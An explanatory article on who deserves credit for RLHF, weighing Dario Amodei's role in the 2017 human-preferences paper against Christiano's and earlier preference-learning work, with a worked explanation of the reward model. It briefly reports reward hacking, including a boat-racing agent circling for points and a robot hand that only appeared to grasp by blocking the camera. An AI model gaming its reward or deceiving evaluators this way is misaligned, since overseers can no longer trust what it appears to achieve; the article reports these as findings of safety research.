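# Did Dario Amodei invent RLHF? Credit for the 2017 human-preferences paper

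## What is claimed about Amodei, and what RLHF is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of how well it behaves. Chatbot developers use it to make raw language models helpful. Many biographies of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, call him the co-inventor of RLHF, and some people shorten that to "inventor".

Amodei did not invent RLHF alone. He is the last of six authors on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. The paper made the method work with deep reinforcement learning, in which a deep neural network chooses the actions. The basic idea is older, as the six authors say in their introduction.

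### The wordings in circulation

Amodei came to AI from biophysics, with a doctorate from Princeton and a postdoctoral position at Stanford's medical school. He worked at the Chinese search company Baidu from November 2014 to October 2015, then at Google Brain, and joined OpenAI in 2016. He led an AI safety team there and later became vice president of research. He left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The 2017 paper therefore dates from his early period at OpenAI, and he had no part in OpenAI's work on RLHF after 2020.

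The boldest wording is on Dario Amodei's own website, where his biography, as of July 2026, contained the sentence "He is also the co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback." The same sentence appears in a plain-text file that the site offers to AI systems. In September 2026, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, similarly described him on its member page, *Dario Amodei*, as "the co-inventor of the reinforcement learning from human feedback technique". A speaker page from the conference organiser Health Evolution matches the Business Roundtable text almost word for word.

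The World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei*, a profile that was online in December 2026, makes the claim twice in one paragraph. The first half says he "co-invented" RLHF, and the second half calls him "the co-inventor". Someone seems to have joined two biographies end to end, since the second half is identical to the text on Amodei's website. The first half also calls him "co-creator of ChatGPT", but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost two years after he left. He led the work on GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends, but that makes him a contributor to an earlier model rather than a co-creator of the product. Whoever edited the profile missed this error and probably did not check the RLHF claim either.

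Organisations usually get such biographies from the person's own office, and the shared sentences suggest that happened here, so these pages don't count as separate sources. They show only how Amodei, or the people who write for him, describe his career.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's biography, *Dario Amodei*, claims less, saying that he "led several teams focused on long-term safety research" at OpenAI, including research on how to build human preferences and values into future AI systems. It describes him as managing and directing research, and does not use the word "invent".

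Anthropic's stock market listing brought a new round of profiles. On 26 October 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares, and trading began on 19 November. That day, Max Zahn described Amodei's career in ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), relying on Anthropic's website. He covered GPT-2, GPT-3, Google Brain and Amodei's doctorate, but did not mention RLHF.

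A day later the phrase appeared in a Chinese headline. On the news site Sina Finance, the account 硬件档案馆 (2026) published *达里奥是RLHF共同发明人，为啥当初要离开OpenAI？*, which asks why Dario, co-inventor of RLHF, left OpenAI. The article opens by saying that many people already know he co-invented RLHF, and it gives no source for the claim. Nine seconds later a different account, 前沿装备志 (2026), made the same claim in *达里奥被称为AI领路人，他到底做对了哪些关键事？*. Both articles end with a notice that AI generated the text from public information. Chinese has no equivalent of "a" or "the", so their term, 共同发明人, can mean either "a co-inventor" or "the co-inventor", and anyone translating it back into English has to choose.

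### Credit to other people

Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, also has an official endorsement. When the American government made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in its press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, that he had "pioneered work on" RLHF at OpenAI. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the announcement to 16 April 2024. The institute's parent agency used the same words the next day on a staff page, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), so these two sources also repeat a single biography.

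"Pioneered work on" is a looser claim than "invented", because a person can pioneer work on something that others began. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that Christiano used to advise, gives a more exact credit that is easier to verify or disprove. It writes in *Paul Christiano* that his work at OpenAI "included leading the research on" the 2017 paper.

Christiano claims less credit than either. His first-person biography for a research training programme, MATS's *Paul Christiano*, did not mention RLHF in August 2026 and described him only as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. In his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he dates his first post on the topic to 2015 but credits Amodei, then his manager, with persuading him to go straight to feedback from real people.

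Academic citations also favour Christiano, because researchers cite the paper as "Christiano et al., 2017", which leaves out Amodei's name. Jan Leike, the second author, gets some of the popular credit too. He was at DeepMind in 2017, later moved to OpenAI, and co-wrote its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Some people credit the 2017 paper to "OpenAI" without naming anyone, which leaves out DeepMind, the employer of half its authors. The title page lists Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, and Tom Brown with only a personal email address.

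### Four different claims

Some of the disagreement is about wording. At least four claims get run together, and they need different evidence:

1. "Amodei invented RLHF." For this to hold, the method would have to start with him, with no earlier system of the same kind and no equal partner.
2. "Amodei is the co-inventor of RLHF." A singular noun with "the" suggests one half of a pair, or at any rate the one partner worth naming.
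3. "Amodei is a co-inventor of RLHF." This leaves room for any number of others. It still requires that the 2017 work was an invention, and that Amodei's share in it was large enough to count.
4. "Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper." Anyone can check this against the title page, and it is true.

Getting from "co-wrote the paper" to "a co-inventor" takes a real argument, because plenty of good papers improve on a method that already exists. Getting from "a co-inventor" to "the co-inventor" takes one small word, and after that a careless writer only has to drop the "co-". (Patent law has a strict test for who counts as a joint inventor. None of these biographies mentions a patent, so the word is informal here and no test stands behind it.)

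Defining "RLHF" is harder, and who invented it depends on the definition. If the term covers any system that learns by trial and error from human judgments, its inventors worked well before 2017. If it means a specific combination of components, credit depends on which components those are.

### How RLHF works

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The part of the system that chooses actions is called the policy. After each action, the environment returns a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward.

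Most tasks people want done have no score. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to write a formula that measures success from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted.

One solution is for a person to demonstrate the task so the machine can learn from the example. This fails when people can't do the task themselves, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Another is for a person to watch the machine and give it rewards directly. But deep RL can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost far too much.

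RLHF gets around the cost with a second neural network. People judge a small sample of the behaviour, the second network learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions then stand in for the people everywhere else. The usual name for this network is the reward model, though the 2017 paper has "reward predictor". In the 2017 version, the process goes like this:

1. The policy acts in its environment and leaves a record of what it observed and did.
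2. The software takes two trajectory segments from that record, each a stretch of one to two seconds, and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the better one, or marks them as equally good, or reports being unable to compare them. Nobody gives a score.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, so that it gives higher totals to the clips people preferred.
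4. An RL algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, exactly as if the reward were real.

The improved policy then produces new behaviour, which provides new clips to compare. In the 2017 system, the policy kept training while people compared clips and the reward model updated.

The step that needs some mathematics is the training of the reward model. The model outputs numbers, whereas people only choose between clips, so something has to connect a pair of numbers to a choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over every moment of the first clip and call the total R₁, then do the same for the second clip and call it R₂. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

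$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where e is about 2.718. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The formula was 65 years old when the 2017 paper came out, so nobody's claim to have invented RLHF can rest on it.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. It then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Because the comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, the authors adjusted the predicted rewards to average zero before passing them to the RL algorithm.

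After the person chooses a clip, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, to which the model gave a 73% chance, and 1.31 if the person picks the second, to which it gave a 27% chance. Training then shifts the totals to reduce the penalty, by an amount that depends on how wrong the prediction was. The table shows one such shift, assuming for simplicity that training can move the two totals directly, with a step size of one half.

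| The person's answer | Penalty | New total, first clip | New total, second clip | New predicted chance for the first clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the first | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 78% |
| Prefers the second | 1.31 | 1.63 | 1.37 | 57% |
| Equally good | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 68% |

The surprising answer moves the prediction by 16 percentage points, the expected one by only 5. Even so, one vote for the second clip does not make the model favour it. That would take more votes of the same kind. (An "equally good" answer counts as half a vote for each clip, and the 2017 system threw out the pairs that people could not compare.)

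A real reward model uses the same network weights to score every clip, so training it on one comparison also changes the scores of other clips, including ones nobody has watched. If the second clip shows a robot landing on its feet and the first shows it falling over, the correction should raise the scores of other landings too. This is why a few hundred comparisons can improve the scores of many more clips, and also why the reward model can be confidently wrong about behaviour unlike anything in its sample.

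In the basic formula, the chance that a person chooses the clip with the lower total falls towards zero as the gap between the totals grows. But people misclick and lose concentration even when one clip is plainly better, so the authors assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss. In the worked example, this lowers the prediction from 73% to 71%. They also trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged the results. To make better use of people's time, they asked them to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude way to choose questions, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

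The policy trains on predicted reward rather than directly on human comparisons. If the reward model overrates a useless behavior, RL will tend to reinforce it. New comparisons can correct this, because a person who sees the behavior on video can choose the other clip, and the reward model then learns to score the behavior lower. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback throughout training kept the policy from exploiting such weaknesses.

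For a chatbot, the policy is a language model, and the person compares written answers to the same prompt instead of video clips. If two answers have predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is still 73%.

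## The case for Amodei: the 2017 paper and his part in it

Whether Amodei co-invented RLHF depends on how much the 2017 paper added and how large his part in it was. He influenced one important feature of the paper's experiments, the use of real people.

### What the paper achieved

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. This let them compare an agent trained on comparisons with one trained on the real reward. In some runs people made the comparisons, and in others a program picked the clip with the higher hidden reward. These simulated answers required no human labor and contained no mistakes.

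Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description, watched pairs of short clips, and answered each in three to five seconds on average. A full run took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The first eight tasks involved simulated robots, with goals such as hopping forward or keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched RL on the real reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons they did slightly better than RL on the real reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers were typically a little less useful than simulated ones, and at worst about half as efficient. The exception was a robot called Ant, where human answers worked clearly better than simulated ones. People had been asked to prefer clips in which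 the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The next seven tasks were Atari video games. The authors blacked out the score on the screen so that the agent couldn't simply read it, and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Overall, the results were mixed:

| Game | Result compared with RL on the real score |
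| --- | --- |
| BeamRider and Pong | Matched it or came close, even with only 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest | Ended near the same level with simulated comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Ended near the same level with simulated comparisons; with human ones, never learned to beat the first level |
| Space Invaders | Never matched it with simulated comparisons, but often passed the first level |
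| Breakout | Never matched it with simulated comparisons, but improved substantially |
| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons |

In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that moves at random almost never does, so it can learn little from the real score. People preferred clips in which the agent got closer to overtaking, and it could learn from those preferences. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg were blunter in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), writing that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

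In the most famous result, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task that had no score. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips by hand, and found the resulting flip much less elegant. With similar amounts of feedback, the team trained another robot to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars instead of passing them (about 1,300).

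The authors gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves, so the backflip is weak evidence that non-experts can teach them. Leike and colleagues nevertheless used it as an example of what a non-expert could do in as little as 30 minutes.

This matters because people had to watch very little of the agent's behaviour. In the Atari runs, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. That is 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the 50 million the agent trained for. At the speed of the clips, watching everything would have taken more than 900 hours per game.

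The longer version of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also compares the costs of computing and human feedback. A day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. The paper argues that because the two were already close, there was little to gain from reducing the human share further. This is the best argument for treating the paper as an invention, because human feedback had looked too expensive for deep RL and the paper brought its cost close to that of the computing.

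### Where the evidence is thin

Every result with human feedback on the fifteen benchmark tasks comes from a single run, while the simulated-feedback results are averaged over five runs for the robots and three for the games. This is a weakness because deep RL results can differ widely between runs. Leike himself said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that if you train the same agent from ten random starting points, the final performance can vary a lot. The Enduro win or the Qbert failure could be partly luck, but it is harder to explain the good results on all eight robots that way.

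For two of the eight robots, an author supplied the "human" answers because the team had run out of time to use contractors.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes experiments that collected all the comparisons at the beginning, using simulated answers. This sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that such failures happen because the reward model gives confident scores to situations it has never seen.

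Feedback throughout training helps with this, but only if the person can see what is happening. OpenAI described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presents scaling human feedback up to deep RL as its key contribution, and it uses existing RL algorithms with mostly standard settings. Any invention in the paper is in combining human feedback with deep RL and showing that this works on hard tasks with a reasonable amount of feedback.

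### Six authors and no list of contributions

The 2017 paper lists its authors as Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, in that order. The conference version lists Brown at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often the senior person who supervised it. Legg was a co-founder of DeepMind, so the order here looks like the usual one for two labs, with the senior person from each at the end. But this is only a custom, and you can infer very little from last place about how much a supervisor did, since some argue over every experiment while others find the money and read the draft.

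Neither version of the paper includes a statement of who did what. The instructions to the contractors contain one small clue, telling them to "ping @tom on slack" if the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes. That is presumably Tom Brown, who therefore probably helped run the system that collected the comparisons.

Amodei's job at the time is easier to establish. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that OpenAI's safety team was so far just him and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. By November his title was Team Lead for Safety Research, according to *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (TWIML AI, 2017). In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders that Anthropic published, one of them refers to the safety team that "Dario started at OpenAI".

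Team size matters here because the manager of a team of two is likely to know the work well, while the head of a department of 200 can be named on a paper he has barely read.

### What Christiano remembers

The best evidence about Amodei's part is Christiano's 2023 account of how he came to use feedback from real people. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought building a working version would be an impactful project. He considered using simulated feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers, but Amodei convinced him that using real human feedback immediately would be more compelling.

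Christiano's testimony is good evidence because he was there and is giving up credit that most readers would otherwise have assigned to him. But it is a brief recollection from about six years later, in an essay mainly about whether RLHF research did more good than harm.

The experiments suggest how much Amodei's advice mattered. With only simulated answers, the paper would have lost the Ant and Enduro results, where people's judgments worked better than the hidden score. It would also have lost the backflip, because a program can't choose the better of two backflips until someone has written a formula for backflips, and the point was to avoid writing one. It would have missed the failure on Qbert, which only appeared with real people. The paper would still have shown that a reward model can recover a known score from a few thousand answers, which is useful, but it wouldn't have shown learning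 from human feedback.

So Amodei influenced the design of the study, but Christiano's account does not support the claim that the idea was Amodei's. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015 and seems to have chosen the project himself, and the advice he remembers was about how to test it. Several earlier teams had also used real people, as the six authors acknowledge. If Amodei argued for using human feedback immediately, Christiano may have planned to use it eventually anyway, in which case Amodei mostly changed the order of the work.

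Christiano's account also leaves out who settled on short clips, who wrote the code, and what the three DeepMind authors did. Leike, at least, had already been thinking along similar lines, having co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites that paper in discussing how to choose the best questions to ask.

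### The problem Amodei had already described

Another argument for Amodei is based on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a year earlier, in 2016. It lists practical ways a machine learning system can behave badly by accident. Amodei is the first author, followed by Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané.

Two of the problems lead fairly directly to RLHF. One is reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, never finishing the race. The other problem, which Amodei called scalable supervision, is that people don't have time to give feedback on everything a system does. He told Wiblin that the 2017 paper addressed both.

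Amodei seems to have understood the problem well before the project began, and he was not merely a manager who happened to be in charge when someone else solved it. But describing a problem is different from solving it. Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and he published his first post on human evaluations before it came out, so the 2016 paper gives little reason to credit Amodei over him.

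Not all of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were new. In the Anthropic conversation, Amodei recalls that he and Olah decided to write down the open problems in AI safety and connect them to the machine learning of the time. Another founder says many of the problems were already in the literature. The same founder calls the paper "almost a kind of political project" and remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

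The political side may explain Amodei's advice to Christiano. Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI doubted anyone could do useful safety work yet, and that he was trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and then with the human-preferences paper. Someone with that aim would want an experiment that sceptical colleagues could watch, with real people teaching a robot to do something new. Amodei said this in 2017, so it independently supports what Christiano remembered in 2023.

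### How people gave credit in 2017

OpenAI's announcement of 13 June 2017 lists its authors as Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. The names are in alphabetical order, so Amodei's position does not indicate that he led the work. The list includes Ray, who is not an author of the paper, and omits Brown, who is, so these are probably just the people who wrote the blog post. OpenAI credited Leike, Martic and Legg in the text as collaborators at DeepMind.

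DeepMind's announcement is dated a day earlier. Leike and colleagues signed it and added a note that names all six researchers, listing Christiano before Amodei among those at OpenAI.

Journalists went to Amodei for comment. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) correctly called him "co-author of the paper". In December, Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017) summarised a Wired report on OpenAI and DeepMind's work and quoted Amodei on behalf of OpenAI. Its headline credited Google and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's funders. Being quoted may have helped attach Amodei's name to the method, but it isn't evidence that he had the idea.

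Amodei was careful about credit. When Wiblin asked him what progress OpenAI had made, he named all five of his co-authors and put Christiano before himself. Elsewhere he called it a paper that "Paul and I wrote", which leaves out four people but still puts Christiano first. He then explained the method in detail, including the clips, the reward model and the need for continuing feedback, and called the result "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post from the same month, also presents the paper as an example of what "his group is working on".

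Amodei also discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong in June 2017, in comments now collected in *All of DarioAmodei's Comments + Replies*. One reader had complained about the number of unexplained settings in the system. Building on an answer from Christiano, Amodei replied that the team had deliberately added human feedback to a typical RL system while changing as little else as possible. He said one exception was the exploration bonus, which they had increased because an agent whose reward function keeps changing needs more incentive to explore. Someone who had only signed off on the project would be unlikely to volunteer that detail.

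His other comment on the paper is one sentence about the title of the forum post. He wrote that it was "probably worth pointing out that DeepMind was also involved", and the poster added Legg's name.

Leike described the work just as modestly. He told Wiblin and Harris that it was done together with OpenAI and called it a "small step into a direction that wasn't explored very much before".

Amodei was still sharing the credit in March 2022, a year after he co-founded Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he listed "the original RL from Human Preferences" among the work Anthropic's seven founders had done between them, which is accurate because Brown was also a founder. In a July 2023 interview before an audience, published as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he explained RLHF as the method behind most chatbots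 and did not mention that he had helped develop it.

In October of that year, Dwarkesh Patel introduced Christiano on the Dwarkesh Podcast as the person who "led the invention" of RLHF. A podcast introduction is no better as evidence than a biography on a company website, but the paper's author order and Christiano's account of how the project began also give him the leading role.

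## The case for earlier researchers: learning from preferences before 2017

Christiano's leading role mostly settles how the six authors should share credit, but not whether they invented a method or improved one. By 2017, other researchers had been building machines that learn from human judgments for more than a decade, and at least one of those machines had all the main parts of RLHF.

### Approval as a reward

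The most direct approach is to treat a person's approval as the reward. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone describe several programs that did this, including Cobot, an agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Cobot's designers fed users' reactions into a standard RL algorithm and published the work in 2006, so RL from human feedback, in the literal sense, is at least that old.

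Unlike Cobot, Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, had a reward model. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER learns from the key presses to predict how much the trainer would approve of each possible action, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent can keep using these predictions after the trainer leaves. The 2017 system reduced the human time it needed in the same way.

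Timing was a problem in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond, so a key press can't be a response to the latest action. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

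Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained the car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By their third game the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, whereas a conventional RL agent that Knox and Stone tried reached about 30 after hundreds of games. (Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to get there.)

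TAMER still differs substantially from RLHF. Its trainers approved or disapproved of single actions instead of comparing behaviours. It had a reward model but left out most of the RL, since its agent maximised only immediate reward, not total reward over time. Knox and Stone argued that a good trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account, so running RL on top would be "unnecessary extra computation".

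### Comparisons instead of scores

In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at Université Paris-Sud, published a system that learned from comparisons. They were interested in swarms of robots, where an engineer can recognise good behaviour by the swarm but doesn't know what reward to give each robot. In their system, a robot shows a behaviour, an expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences before choosing what to show next. Their follow-up paper, *APRIL* (2012), improved how the robot chooses, so the expert has to answer fewer questions.

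Others were working on the same problem. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare short clips because they are easier to judge than whole performances. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues built a system that learned which action was better in a given situation. An earlier version involved no human expert and, according to Wilson and colleagues, relied on knowing the reward. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues explain the motive with an example from medicine, where an RL designer has to put a number on a patient's death and any number is fairly arbitrary.

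In 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama, Toyomi Meguro and Yasuhiro Minami applied preference learning to dialogue control. Of the earlier papers, theirs is the closest in subject to a chatbot. Christiano and colleagues cite it without further comment in a list of previous work on human ratings and rankings.

*Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) describes a training loop much like the one in the 2017 paper. The loop repeats four steps: estimate what the expert values, improve the policy, collect new behaviour, and ask for new preferences. Like the 2017 system, it is model-free, meaning that the agent learns from experience without a built-in or learned simulation of its surroundings. Most earlier systems for continuous control had needed such a simulation.

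These researchers mostly tested their systems with a program in place of the expert. But in a 2013 workshop paper, *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained a real robot by judging its attempts themselves. The robot, a small e-puck with a camera, had to find its way to another robot whose lights were on. After each attempt, the person triggered its front sensors to mean "better than the best so far" or its back sensors to mean "worse". In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach its target after five judgments. In one run, a wrong judgment misled the robot until the next one corrected it.

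This is a small but complete example of RLHF. The person compared behaviours, the robot learned a score from the comparisons, and a textbook RL algorithm trained the policy to maximise that score. This was only possible because the researchers had reduced the camera image to sixteen situations and the robot's choices to five by hand.

| System | What the judge assessed | Learned a reward? | How the policy improved | Tasks | Real people? |
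| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | Recent actions, as good or bad | Yes, predicted approval | Took the action with the highest prediction | Tetris, Mountain Car | Yes, including non-programmers |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole run against the best so far | Yes | Direct search for a better policy | Mountain Car, simulated cancer treatment | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short clips with the same starting point | No, inferred the expert's policy | Picked the likeliest policy, without RL | Four simulated control tasks | No |
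| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011–12 | Actions in a given situation | No, learned to rank actions | Repeatedly adopted the higher-ranked actions | Simulated cancer treatment | No |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2013 | A whole run against the best so far | Yes | RL | E-puck robot, grid world | Yes, the authors, for the robot |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | A whole run against the best so far | Yes | RL, or direct search for the bicycle | Grid world, pole balancing, bicycle, Nao humanoid robot | Simulated, except perhaps for the Nao |
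| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Two whole runs | Yes | Model-free RL | Four simulated tasks | No |

### The 2012 loop beside the 2017 loop

APRIL is worth following in detail, because it is one of two systems that Christiano and his co-authors named as having the same basic approach as theirs. In its Mountain Car experiment, the loop goes like this:

1. **The agent acts.** A neural network with 37 adjustable numbers drives the car for up to 1,000 steps. Software groups the sensor and motor readings into clusters, each a kind of situation, and describes the run by the share of time spent in each. The 2017 system used much larger networks and passed observations to the reward model without any such summary.
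2. **The expert compares.** The expert ranks the whole run against the best one so far. In 2017 people compared two clips of a second or two, taken from anywhere in training.
3. **The agent learns a score.** APRIL gives each cluster a weight, and a run's score is the average of those weights over its time steps. The weights have to put the better run of each pair at least one point ahead, with a penalty for any pair that falls short, and among the weights that manage this APRIL prefers small ones. The 2017 system trained a neural network with the Bradley–Terry formula instead.
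4. **The agent improves.** APRIL searches for a policy whose next run is likely to give the expert something better than the current best. In 2017 an RL algorithm maximised the predicted reward, and a separate procedure chose the questions.

Here is a made-up example of the third step. Suppose there are three clusters: the valley floor, the left slope and the right slope. In the first run, the car spends 80% of its time on the valley floor and 10% on each slope. The expert prefers the second run, where the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The smallest weights that put the second run one point ahead are −2.14 for the valley floor, 1.43 for the left slope and 0.71 for the right. The first run then scores −1.5 and the second −0.5. A third run with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% would score −0.21, so APRIL can predict, before anyone has seen that run, that the expert will prefer it to the other two.

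Each weight works as a reward for being in a certain kind of situation, so together the weights serve as a reward model. With three clusters, one answer is enough for a first guess, while a neural network that must learn its own categories from a video game's pixels needs thousands of answers.

The real APRIL chooses what to show next in a more elaborate way, which makes each comparison more useful. For each candidate, it fits the weights twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had preferred the old one. It then estimates how good the winner would be on average, giving more influence to the fit that agrees more easily with earlier answers. Akrour and colleagues averaged their results over 101 runs of the experiment and found that, after about 15 comparisons, APRIL caught up with a rival method that had started with an expert's demonstration. However,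 the expert making the comparisons was a program that preferred whichever run reached the top soonest or got closest to it.

APRIL also hints at the short clips used in the 2017 paper. Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert might dislike a run because of some fragment of it, and they proposed learning preferences about fragments as future work.

### What the 2017 authors and their reviewers said

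Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their method of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. Their main change to Wilson's queries was that the two clips no longer had to begin from the same situation, because it is hard to put an agent into any situation one chooses. OpenAI also said publicly that researchers had explored machine learning with human feedback before, and described its own contribution as scaling the approach up to much more complicated tasks.

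NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Christiano and colleagues' paper, published three reviews of it. The first reviewer noted that the paper had little theory and no guarantees, but liked the problem, approach and experiments, and expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community". The second wrote only a few lines, calling the method a trivial extension of existing ones "without any major difficulties". The third found the paper generally interesting and technically sound but "rather incremental", and hesitated to accept it because it was too close to earlier preference-based RL, naming Wirth's 2016 paper.

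The third reviewer had a point, because Wirth and colleagues had the same cycle of learning a reward, improving the policy and asking for preferences again. Part of their formula for fitting the reward also has the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model. Two of the three reviewers thought the 2017 algorithm was not new in outline, and the authors hardly disagreed.

The second reviewer's remark about difficulties is less convincing. Christiano and colleagues had to change the training procedure to work with neural reward models, and some versions failed badly, including one whose Pong agents learned never to score. They also tested Wilson's idea of using clips and found that, on the robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result.

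### What was new in 2017

The usual reply to the case for earlier researchers is only partly right. The argument is that they relied on simulated judges, hand-made features and small tasks, whereas the 2017 system learned hard tasks from raw images and non-expert judges.

The point about judges is the weakest, though it was a fair criticism of Wilson's experiments and of most other work that used comparisons. Knox and Stone had used lay trainers eight years before the 2017 paper, and Akrour and colleagues had trained the e-puck themselves. The paper's contribution here was the scale of its human study, in which contractors made thousands of comparisons.

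Christiano and colleagues' point about features is also too broad. They wrote that Akrour's 2012 and 2014 systems could assume a reward based on "hand-coded features", but APRIL found its clusters automatically, and Akrour and colleagues said that this required no domain knowledge. Wirth and colleagues built their features around situations that the agent had already met. Still, all these systems gave each feature a weight and added up the results, which works only if the features already capture what the expert cares about. A deep network can learn its own features, which made it possible to learn Atari games.

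The 2017 tasks were much more complex than earlier ones. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, whereas the 2017 robots had dozens. Christiano and colleagues included the easiest of their eight tasks, a simple pendulum, because its complexity was typical of earlier work.

They also reported cutting the human interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or about a thousandfold, compared with having a person give feedback on everything the agent does. In the Atari runs, people gave one answer for about every 9,000 steps of training. The reduction is not relative to earlier preference-based systems. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times more comparisons than Akrour's work, although short clips kept the increase in human time to less than tenfold.

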